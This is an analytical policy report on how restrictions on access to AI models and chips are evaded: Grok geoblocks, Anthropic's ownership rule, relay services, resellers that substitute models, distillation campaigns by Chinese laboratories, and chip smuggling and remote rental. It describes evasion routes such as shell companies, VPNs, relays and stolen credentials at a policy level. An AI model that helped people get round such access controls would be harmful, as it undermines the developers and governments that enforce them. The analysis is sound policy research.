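X's January 2026 geoblock on Grok's sexualised images of real people applies in the UK, according to TechSpot (2026). Users could get around X's other restrictions on Grok without a VPN. TechSpot reported that an earlier one stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok, but left image editing available through X's desktop site and app. After X announced that only paying subscribers could create or edit images with Grok, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit them through a button on the picture. That test concerned the subscriber limit, not the geoblock, but a geoblock fails in the same way if it covers one route to a function and leaves another open. The suicide forum's login page had the same kind of fault.

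Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" and continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no finding, as its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows. The Act Ofcom enforces does not cover image generation by the standalone Grok service, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

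In March 2026, a Dutch court went further and banned Grok from generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Offlimits, an organisation that combats online abuse, had brought the summary proceedings. The court had "justified doubt" that the companies' existing measures worked, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

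This order protects people based on where the victim lives, but X's geoblock depends on where the user is. Someone in Brazil can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht, and a geofence around the Netherlands would not stop them. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok may therefore not offer the function anywhere in the world, because it doesn't check where the people in the photographs live. Its lawyer said the same to Tech Policy Press, in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Offlimits won the case and this is its own reading of the order, but it is hard to see how else X could reliably comply.

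For many dangerous capabilities, blocking users in a country does not protect the people there. A model that refuses every user in France can still help someone elsewhere attack a hospital in Lyon. The developer usually can't refuse only the requests aimed at French targets either, because a user can ask for a flaw in a piece of software without saying whose computers run it. To protect the hospital, the developer would have to restrict the capability for users everywhere, or at least for those it has not vetted.

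## Foreign subsidiaries, resellers and relay services

A geofence checks where a request appears to come from, so it lets through a request that an offshore intermediary sends on someone else's behalf. Hosted models have four main kinds of intermediary, which differ mostly in how much the developer can still find out about the person asking.

| Intermediary | Who contracts with the developer | What the developer sees | What the developer loses |
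|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary in a third country | The subsidiary | A named company and its requests | Certainty about who in the wider group gets the answers |
| Cloud platform that resells the model | The platform, which has its own contract with the customer | Whatever its agreement with the platform provides | Direct control of identity checks, billing records and perhaps logs |
| Product built on the model | The product's maker | The maker's account | The names and locations of the product's users |
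| Relay service | Whoever registered the relay's accounts, sometimes under a false identity | Accounts that resemble ordinary customers | The real user's identity, location and history |

The safeguards trained into a model apply no matter who is asking, provided the intermediary passes the request to that model. Intermediaries do more to weaken measures that depend on knowing the user. A developer can't ban a person it can't identify, and it may not notice that fifty harmless-looking requests from fifty accounts all came from one hacker.

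An intermediary seldom changes the developer's own duties, and California's apply whoever the customers are.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from regions it doesn't support, wherever that company operates. A Singapore company owned by a Hangzhou group may not use Claude, even if its whole staff lives in Singapore. Later that month, the US government issued a similar 50 percent rule for affiliates of blacklisted firms.

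Ownership is harder to check than location. Requests come with a network address but don't show who owns the customer, so Anthropic has to rely on company registers and on what customers tell it. The percentage threshold also leaves some cases open to dispute. A joint venture in which a Beijing company holds 49 percent is below the threshold, although Anthropic could still object if the Beijing company controls it.

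In July 2026 the Financial Times described how large Chinese companies had got round the rule. The Free Press Journal, relaying the findings, reports that the financial group Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs.

Both practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Ant's accounts were linked to a company whose ownership Anthropic could in principle look up, but ByteDance's engineers signed up as private individuals, so an ownership check would have found nothing. Anthropic would have had to notice the VPN or some other sign of their location.

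Anthropic replied that it explicitly prohibits access from China and is the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms incorporated elsewhere. It said it keeps updating its detection systems and bans the accounts it finds. According to The Free Press Journal, the signs Anthropic monitors include the time zone set on a user's computer.

### OpenAI and Google sell to Singapore subsidiaries

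The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups by telling the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but accepts certain Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and monitor for misuse. Google responded that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong and that its policies forbid distillation.

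The seller permitted these sales, and they were lawful. As The News International explains, US export controls target particular entities and locations, and Singapore isn't restricted. The parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list, but that doesn't make the sales unlawful. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court as "arbitrary and capricious".

OpenAI's policy has an advantage over Anthropic's because a subsidiary that buys openly is an identified customer whose activity the developer can monitor. OpenAI said it had suspended access to its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation. If OpenAI had refused those customers from the start, some might have turned to relays, where it would have had more trouble identifying them.

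But OpenAI can monitor only what happens on its own servers. Nothing technical stops an employee in Singapore from forwarding any number of answers to colleagues in Hangzhou. By the time OpenAI detected the suspicious activity, the users presumably already had the outputs. Openness helps more against misuse that takes repeated access, such as a long hacking campaign, than against misuse that takes only a few weeks of access.

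Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticised the White House for talking about beating China in AI while neglecting export controls, which McGuire considers the most effective way to do so. Congress has considered a partial remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, but had not passed it when Representative Mike Lawler spoke to Fortune (2026) in June. Lawler said the act would close a loophole that lets adversaries reach sensitive technology through the cloud. Such a law might do little about an ordinary chatbot subscription unless the government also controlled the model behind it.

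Anthropic warned investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that future laws or orders could still stop it from serving customers linked to China, or require it to add technical access controls (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). Anthropic would lose less from this wider ban than OpenAI or Google would, since it already refuses most of those customers.

### Cloud platforms and products built on a model

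Some of the Chinese companies in the Financial Times report reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft holds these customers' accounts and bills them, so Anthropic's ownership rule works only if Microsoft applies it too. Anthropic permits buying through a cloud platform, but these subsidiaries breached its terms because Chinese companies owned them.

Splitting customers between platforms also makes patterns harder to see. If one group runs 300 accounts, split evenly between Anthropic and two cloud hosts, each company sees only 100 of them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it sometimes relied on partners who had observed the same actors on their own platforms. It now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other laboratories.

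According to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), by October 2026 some resellers had created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that posed as legitimate business customers and signed enterprise agreements with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud division. A shell company registered in the United States passes a location check, and it may pass an ownership check if the paperwork hides its real owners. Reselling access to China would breach Anthropic's terms, and lying about the owners to get the contract might also be fraud, depending on local law.

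A product built on someone else's model puts another company between the developer and the user. Suppose Birch, the São Paulo company in the earlier example, sold its program to a firm in Shanghai. Alder, the model's developer, would see more requests from Birch's account, but nothing would obviously link them to China. Birch would know the firm's name and could keep records of its use, but Alder would have to ask Birch for them.

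Whether that sale is allowed depends on the contract. Anthropic's terms extend its regional policy to the users of its customers' products, so a company in Birch's position would breach them. Alder's terms would allow the same sale if they restricted only direct accounts. Export law could still forbid it, for instance if the US government restricted the model itself.

### The market in relay access

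*Real Money, Fake Models* distinguishes relay services, which it calls "shadow APIs", from legitimate resellers. A legitimate reseller documents where it sends requests, discloses which company runs it and serves only authorised regions. A relay service hides its route to the model and usually its owner. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services in the study.

The American security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays serving users in China, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and the count later passed 80,000. They were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no host had more than about 11 percent of them, so pressure on one hosting company would have little effect on the market.

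The number of relays doesn't show how many people use them, however. A relay may serve thousands of people or just the person who set it up, and it is hard to tell which from the scan. Traffic is a better measure of use. Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong to one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

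Relays can sell access for far less than the official price. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), quotes an advertisement offering "pure-blood Claude" at a multiplier of 0.07, apparently 7 percent of the official price. The Korean columnist 안 (2026) puts the going rate at about 10 percent in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*.

At those prices, an excluded user in Beijing pays $10 for what costs a permitted customer in Boston $100. Relays can charge so little partly because of how they get their accounts. Team Cymru believes that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials, and relay software can turn a flat-rate subscription into access that the operator sells by the request. The AI company therefore bears some of the cost of this access, so it has a commercial reason to tighten its free offers even if it doesn't care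 where its users are. Prices are also low because some buyers don't get the model they paid for.

Payment checks may not help much either. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes cryptocurrency as one of the things sustaining this market. A relay customer who pays in cryptocurrency leaves no bank or billing address to check. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It also says Chinese companies are sidestepping US export controls, though much of this trade breaks only private companies' terms.

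### Are relay services legal?

Selling Claude through a relay clearly breaches Anthropic's ban on unauthorised resale. It probably breaks Chinese law as well, since the Interim Measures apply to services for the Chinese public. *Real Money, Fake Models* concludes that the sellers violate both the AI companies' contracts and Chinese regulatory requirements. If a relay runs on stolen credentials, the theft is a crime in most places regardless of any AI rule.

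The relay's customers may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, in which case Anthropic has no contract with them to enforce. US law restricted only a few models at the time, but a relay that supplied one of them to China would be helping its customers evade a legal control.

The Chinese government also objects to relays, because of its own security concerns. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about leaks and backdoors in June 2026. A relay operator can read whatever passes through the service, such as a company's source code, and the warning raised fears of illicit data trading. Two weeks later, *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (中新网, 2026), a report on the website of the state-run China News Service, described a "storm" of rectification facing the relay business.

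Resellers were still operating openly in October. The Information described an office building in Haidian, a Beijing district full of universities and technology companies, where six of about thirty tenants were reportedly selling access to American models. Haidian is probably far from typical, but IANS, citing a South Korean newspaper's account of the same investigation, mentions tens of thousands of resellers across China.

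In March 2026, Anthropic added a hidden check to Claude Code, its programming tool, to detect users connecting through relays. The check sent back information about the user's system and any proxy in use. A Reddit user exposed it at the end of June and called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described it as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and the team removed it on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware. A covert check also runs on the machines of permitted users, who have reason to object, and it becomes much less useful once people know about it.

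Days later, Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code and switch to its own coding platform, Qoder, a person familiar with the order told Reuters. Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic's ownership rule already barred Alibaba's employees from using the tool for the company, so the order suggests that some had been using it anyway.

### Do resellers deliver the model they advertise?

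Someone who buys "Claude" from an anonymous reseller can't easily tell which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* investigated this problem for other companies' models.

The researchers began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that published their code and used a model through an API, 21 called at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers searched for those resellers' addresses in other public code and found 17 resellers and 187 research papers that had used them. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, which covered only a small part of the market but was enough for a close comparison with the official services. The eight models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and did not include Claude.

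The researchers identified models by fingerprinting, which means sending a model a fixed set of questions and comparing its replies with those of known models. In a trial with models whose identity they knew, the method was right 96 percent of the time. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the test. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked more like a small open-weight Chinese model, and one reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled another such model.

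In four of the eleven failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A fraudulent service has little reason to substitute such a model, so careless routing or a mistaken fingerprint may explain some of the mismatches.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37 percent through each of them, compared with about 84 percent through Google. The study couldn't establish why, but the resellers may have changed the model's settings or cut its answers short.

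The safety results are mixed. On one set of harmful requests, disguised by a simple encoding, a reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 for harmfulness, compared with 0.02 for the official version. With a different disguise, the resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful help than the official version, scoring about 0.67 compared with 0.90. A user who goes through a reseller therefore doesn't reliably get a less restrained model, and may get a worse one.

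Fake models reduce leakage, because a user who pays for a frontier model and gets a small open one hasn't obtained the capability. In the earlier leakage example, 15 percent of blocked users found another route. If all of them went to resellers and 46 percent received a different model, only about 8 percent of blocked users would have reached the real one. This estimate is too reassuring, because three resellers can't represent a market of thousands, and a competent hacking group would test the model it had bought and change supplier if it failed. A student polishing an essay might never notice the substitution.

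### Distillation campaigns

A rival developer that distils a model needs an account only until it has collected enough answers, while a relay customer who wants help with code needs continuing access.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

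The largest accusation, against Alibaba, came in June. According to a letter to two senators described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. The 28.8 million exchanges over those 45 days average 640,000 a day, or about 26 a day for each of the roughly 25,000 accounts, which is fewer than a busy programmer sends. Use surely varied more between accounts, but the average explains why limits on individual accounts don't catch these campaigns and why Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts instead.

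If Anthropic has described these campaigns correctly, they all breached its terms. Using fraudulent accounts may also break laws against deception. Distillation itself is a standard technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and companies routinely use it on their own models.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) extended the accusation to two more Chinese companies, StepFun and Z.AI, and named OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as targets along with Claude. It described requests sent through official APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and relays that switched automatically to another route when one closed. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

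Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. China's Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory on the industry's behalf, calling the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

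The American government has so far done less than its statements suggest. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of those laboratories' development. Anthropic's figures measure how much the laboratories queried Claude, not how much their models learned from its answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results, which only the accused companies can do.

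If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 29 billion tokens. The first stage of training a large model might use 40 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would add less than 0.1 percent. Later stages, which train the model to write code or use tools, need far less data of much higher quality, and 29 billion tokens would be a lot for those stages. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax targeted these same skills. Distillation could therefore transfer a good part of Claude's programming skill without transferring all of its knowledge.

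The agencies' advisory is less reliable than its authorship suggests. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The advisory also lists an OpenAI model with published weights, which Moonshot could have downloaded freely. These errors don't refute the main charge, but they make it hard to rely on the details.

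One of those details is the claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and researchers were already debating Kimi K3 by 23 July. Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks, and the US order took Fable 5 offline for at least part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but could hardly have used them to build the model from the start. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, some of whom credited the model's own technical innovations.

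Relay traffic hasn't settled whether relays are used to harvest model answers. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the contents. Programming tools would produce a similar imbalance, since they often resend long files to get a short correction back. Someone harvesting answers would presumably want longer ones, which would make downloads a larger share of the traffic.

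The agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. If a relay mixes a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers, some of those customers will also get altered answers. A legitimate user whom a company wrongly suspects would get them too, with no warning that the model had become less reliable.

Anthropic thinks a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because the developer can leave refusals out of the training data, but it can also add safeguards of its own. Anthropic doesn't control that choice, and the legal duties for the new model fall on the developer. A laboratory in Beijing must follow China's content rules, and also the EU's AI Act if it places the model on the European market. Anthropic still has to assess and report on Claude, but California's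 requirement to protect unreleased weights doesn't prevent distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights.

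## What export controls on AI chips show about evasion

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how a territorial exclusion works when criminal law backs it. Anthropic can do little more than suspend a customer who breaks its regional policy, whereas conspiring to break the chip controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Even so, smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, often through companies in third countries. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent the same chips abroad legally.

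### How the controls follow a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Before shipping anything, an exporter has to check four things:

1. The item. Each product has a classification code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090.
2. The destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.
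3. The end user and end use. Some companies are on a blacklist, and some uses need permission whoever the buyer is.
4. The licence. If any of these facts creates a licence requirement, the exporter needs a licence from BIS or an exception that covers the sale.

US export controls on AI chips continue to apply after the sale. In 2025, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally needed no US licence to buy a server full of Nvidia's H100 chips, but it would have needed one to send the server on to Shenzhen, because US law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another. The controls bind anyone who handles the chip, whereas a use-territory clause in a software licence binds only the people who accepted it. To enforce the controls, the US government still has to find and reach the person who has the chip.

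A Chinese company can't avoid the chip export rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, BIS clarified in May 2026 that certain licence requirements apply to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. The Singapore subsidiaries that lawfully buy access to OpenAI's models would therefore need a licence to buy the chips.

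### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, buy large numbers of chips from manufacturers and divert some.

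The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though they considered the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives a newer estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median for the period up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The physical number is lower, at around 466,000 chips, because a newer, faster chip counts as several H100s. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, but only about 3 percent of the world's.

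Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and journalism, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

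The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If they have found 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considered roughly that range of rates, with a median of 25 percent, and drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable analogies but not evidence about chips. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, so a mistake about either would change the result a lot.

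Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is fairly close to CNAS's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on CNAS's work and both groups relied on some of the same news reports. Still, a total in the low tens of thousands now seems unlikely, given the volumes that prosecutors allege in single cases.

None of these figures is a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. They would presumably have bought far more than they did, so the controls may well have kept out more chips than smugglers brought in.

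Smuggling also changes with the rules. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier limits. The Financial Times, which Epoch AI cites, reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July.

### What the third-country company does

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men in the largest AI chip diversion case up to that point. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed a company in South-East Asia to order servers as if they were for its own use. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro.

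The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The company allegedly supplied false documents naming itself as the end user. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to check, the defendants had allegedly filled its warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. US government inspectors were due to see some of the same replicas. No court has ruled on these allegations.

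On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and named Megaspeed for the first time in the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used front companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly also financed the purchases. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke the law.

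Megaspeed illustrates how hard it is to tell a front from a real business. A company that runs data centres has a good reason to order thousands of chips, so a large order alone is weak evidence of evasion. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. In April, Epoch AI still considered it possible that none of the other 50,000 or so had gone to China. The new charges make that less plausible, though they remain unproven.

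Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand.

Enforcement funding has been small compared with smugglers' profits. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably netted $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcing export controls. Prosecutors also can't reach everyone they charge, and two of the three defendants in the December indictment are fugitives. As Epoch AI notes, selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so vendors there face little legal risk at home.

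CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. This would act as a geofence for hardware, and a replica presumably couldn't pass the test. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes focusing on sale and shipment instead, by certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved logistics companies.

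### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company can get computing power without owning or importing chips by renting them in another country's data centre and sending its data there. Unlike smuggling, this was regulatory arbitrage rather than evasion. Epoch AI left it out of its smuggling estimate because US rules in April 2026 generally allowed it, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

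In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers. INF Tech couldn't have imported those chips into China without a US licence, but the servers never entered the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since restricted such deals. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or owned by a parent there. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Jakarta starts serving a Chinese customer on that scale, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have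 not moved.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each much faster than an H100, would exceed it several times over.

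Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this requirement.

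The rule still leaves room for arbitrage because it adds up computing power only within one data centre or a linked group of them. Smaller rentals from unconnected operators may stay below the threshold. That would help a company running a modest model more than one training a frontier model, because frontier training normally needs many chips working closely together.

It is also now less certain that the earlier rentals were all lawful. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments. A company that relied on a gap in the rules may find that BIS never accepted that the gap existed.

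### The suspended ownership rule

If a blacklist covers only the companies named on it, a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Anthropic had introduced its own ownership rule for Claude earlier that month.

The government's rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension on the day the first American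 suspension was due to end. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension as part of the truce.

The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips than for the many less sensitive goods that only blacklisted companies need a licence to buy. This is because the separate headquarters rule already covers sales of those chips to subsidiaries of Chinese groups, even if the parent is not blacklisted.

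Anthropic's customer policy has outlasted the government's rule. A company doesn't have to give up such a policy in exchange for rare earths or tariff cuts, though it may drop it for commercial reasons. But Anthropic can't imprison anyone for lying about who owns a subsidiary.

### Clauses that forbid sending goods to Russia

The EU has tried to control re-exports through contracts. In December 2023, it added Article 12g to its main regulation on trade sanctions against Russia. Since 20 March 2024, the article has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to prohibit buyers, by contract, from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there. The goods include aircraft parts, firearms and electronic components of the kind found in Russian weapons. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

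The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must inform its national authority. These requirements give the clause more force than the territorial terms in Meta's or Tencent's licences, which no law required the companies to write or enforce. But the clause directly binds only the first buyer. If a dealer in Bishkek resells a component without passing on the restriction, the next buyer has made no promise to the European exporter.

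Trade data show why the EU is concerned but not how well the clause works. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, which is in a customs union with Russia, rose several-fold after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and remained far above their pre-war level after the clause took effect. That comparison is crude because total exports include cars, clothes and other goods that Article 12g doesn't cover. Even a fall in exports of the listed goods would be hard to attribute to the clause. The same week the EU adopted it, the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that supported Russia's military industry, which gave dealers and their banks a separate reason to stop.

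### The approved list for the United Arab Emirates

A blacklist restricts only the parties it names. In July 2026 BIS took the opposite approach for advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates by still requiring a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

The list covers UAE government agencies, subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies, and two Emirati companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* names the two as G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and its cloud subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define this condition. Other companies can ask BIS to add them, and the government is supposed to decide within 30 days after considering their compliance record.

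This approach makes a new shell company much less useful. Under a blacklist, a newly registered company is unrestricted until an official discovers its purpose, whereas the UAE scheme doesn't let it receive advanced chips without a licence until BIS has examined it. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify automatically either, so a buyer can't rely on a loose connection to an approved agency.

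An approved company must still follow the restrictions on end users and end uses. These include the November rule on remote access, so G42 should need a licence to rent significant computing power to a Chinese company, even though it can receive the chips without one.

Export controls burden honest companies that have to wait for approval or can't get it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the same drawback, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when it spent weeks asking for access to Claude Mythos.

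### Which lessons apply to models

Chips are countable, scarce and slow to move. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but a developer can switch off access to a model it hosts.

| | AI chips | Published or stolen weights | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one successful leak provides | A limited amount of computing power | A complete copy of the model | Use of the model until someone closes the account |
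| How the supplier might notice | Chips are missing when someone counts them | Often it can't, because the original is still there | Unusual accounts or traffic |
| What it can do afterwards | Stop further deliveries | Very little | Suspend access immediately |
| What an excluded user pays | Often 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price | Nothing for the file, if it is public | Often about a tenth of the official price, through a relay |

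Partial success is worth more in controlling chips than in protecting model weights. Halving the number of chips a country obtains roughly halves the computing power it gets from them. But if security measures stop 99 attempts to steal a model's weights and the hundredth succeeds, the thief has the whole model and can share it with those whose attempts failed.

Epoch AI found that smuggled chips often sell at a premium, which suggests that export controls raise costs even for buyers who evade them. By contrast, relay services advertise Claude, a hosted model, to excluded users for less than permitted customers pay.

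Suppliers can revoke hosted access, which gives it one clear advantage over chips. Anthropic can ban a fraudulent account within minutes of finding it, whereas Nvidia can't switch off a processor in Shenzhen.

Controls on chips and controls on models can support each other. A few good computers may be enough for one person to run a stolen or published model, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely someone uses a leaked model, even though they don't prevent the leak. They offer little protection if a single copy is enough to find a dangerous flaw.

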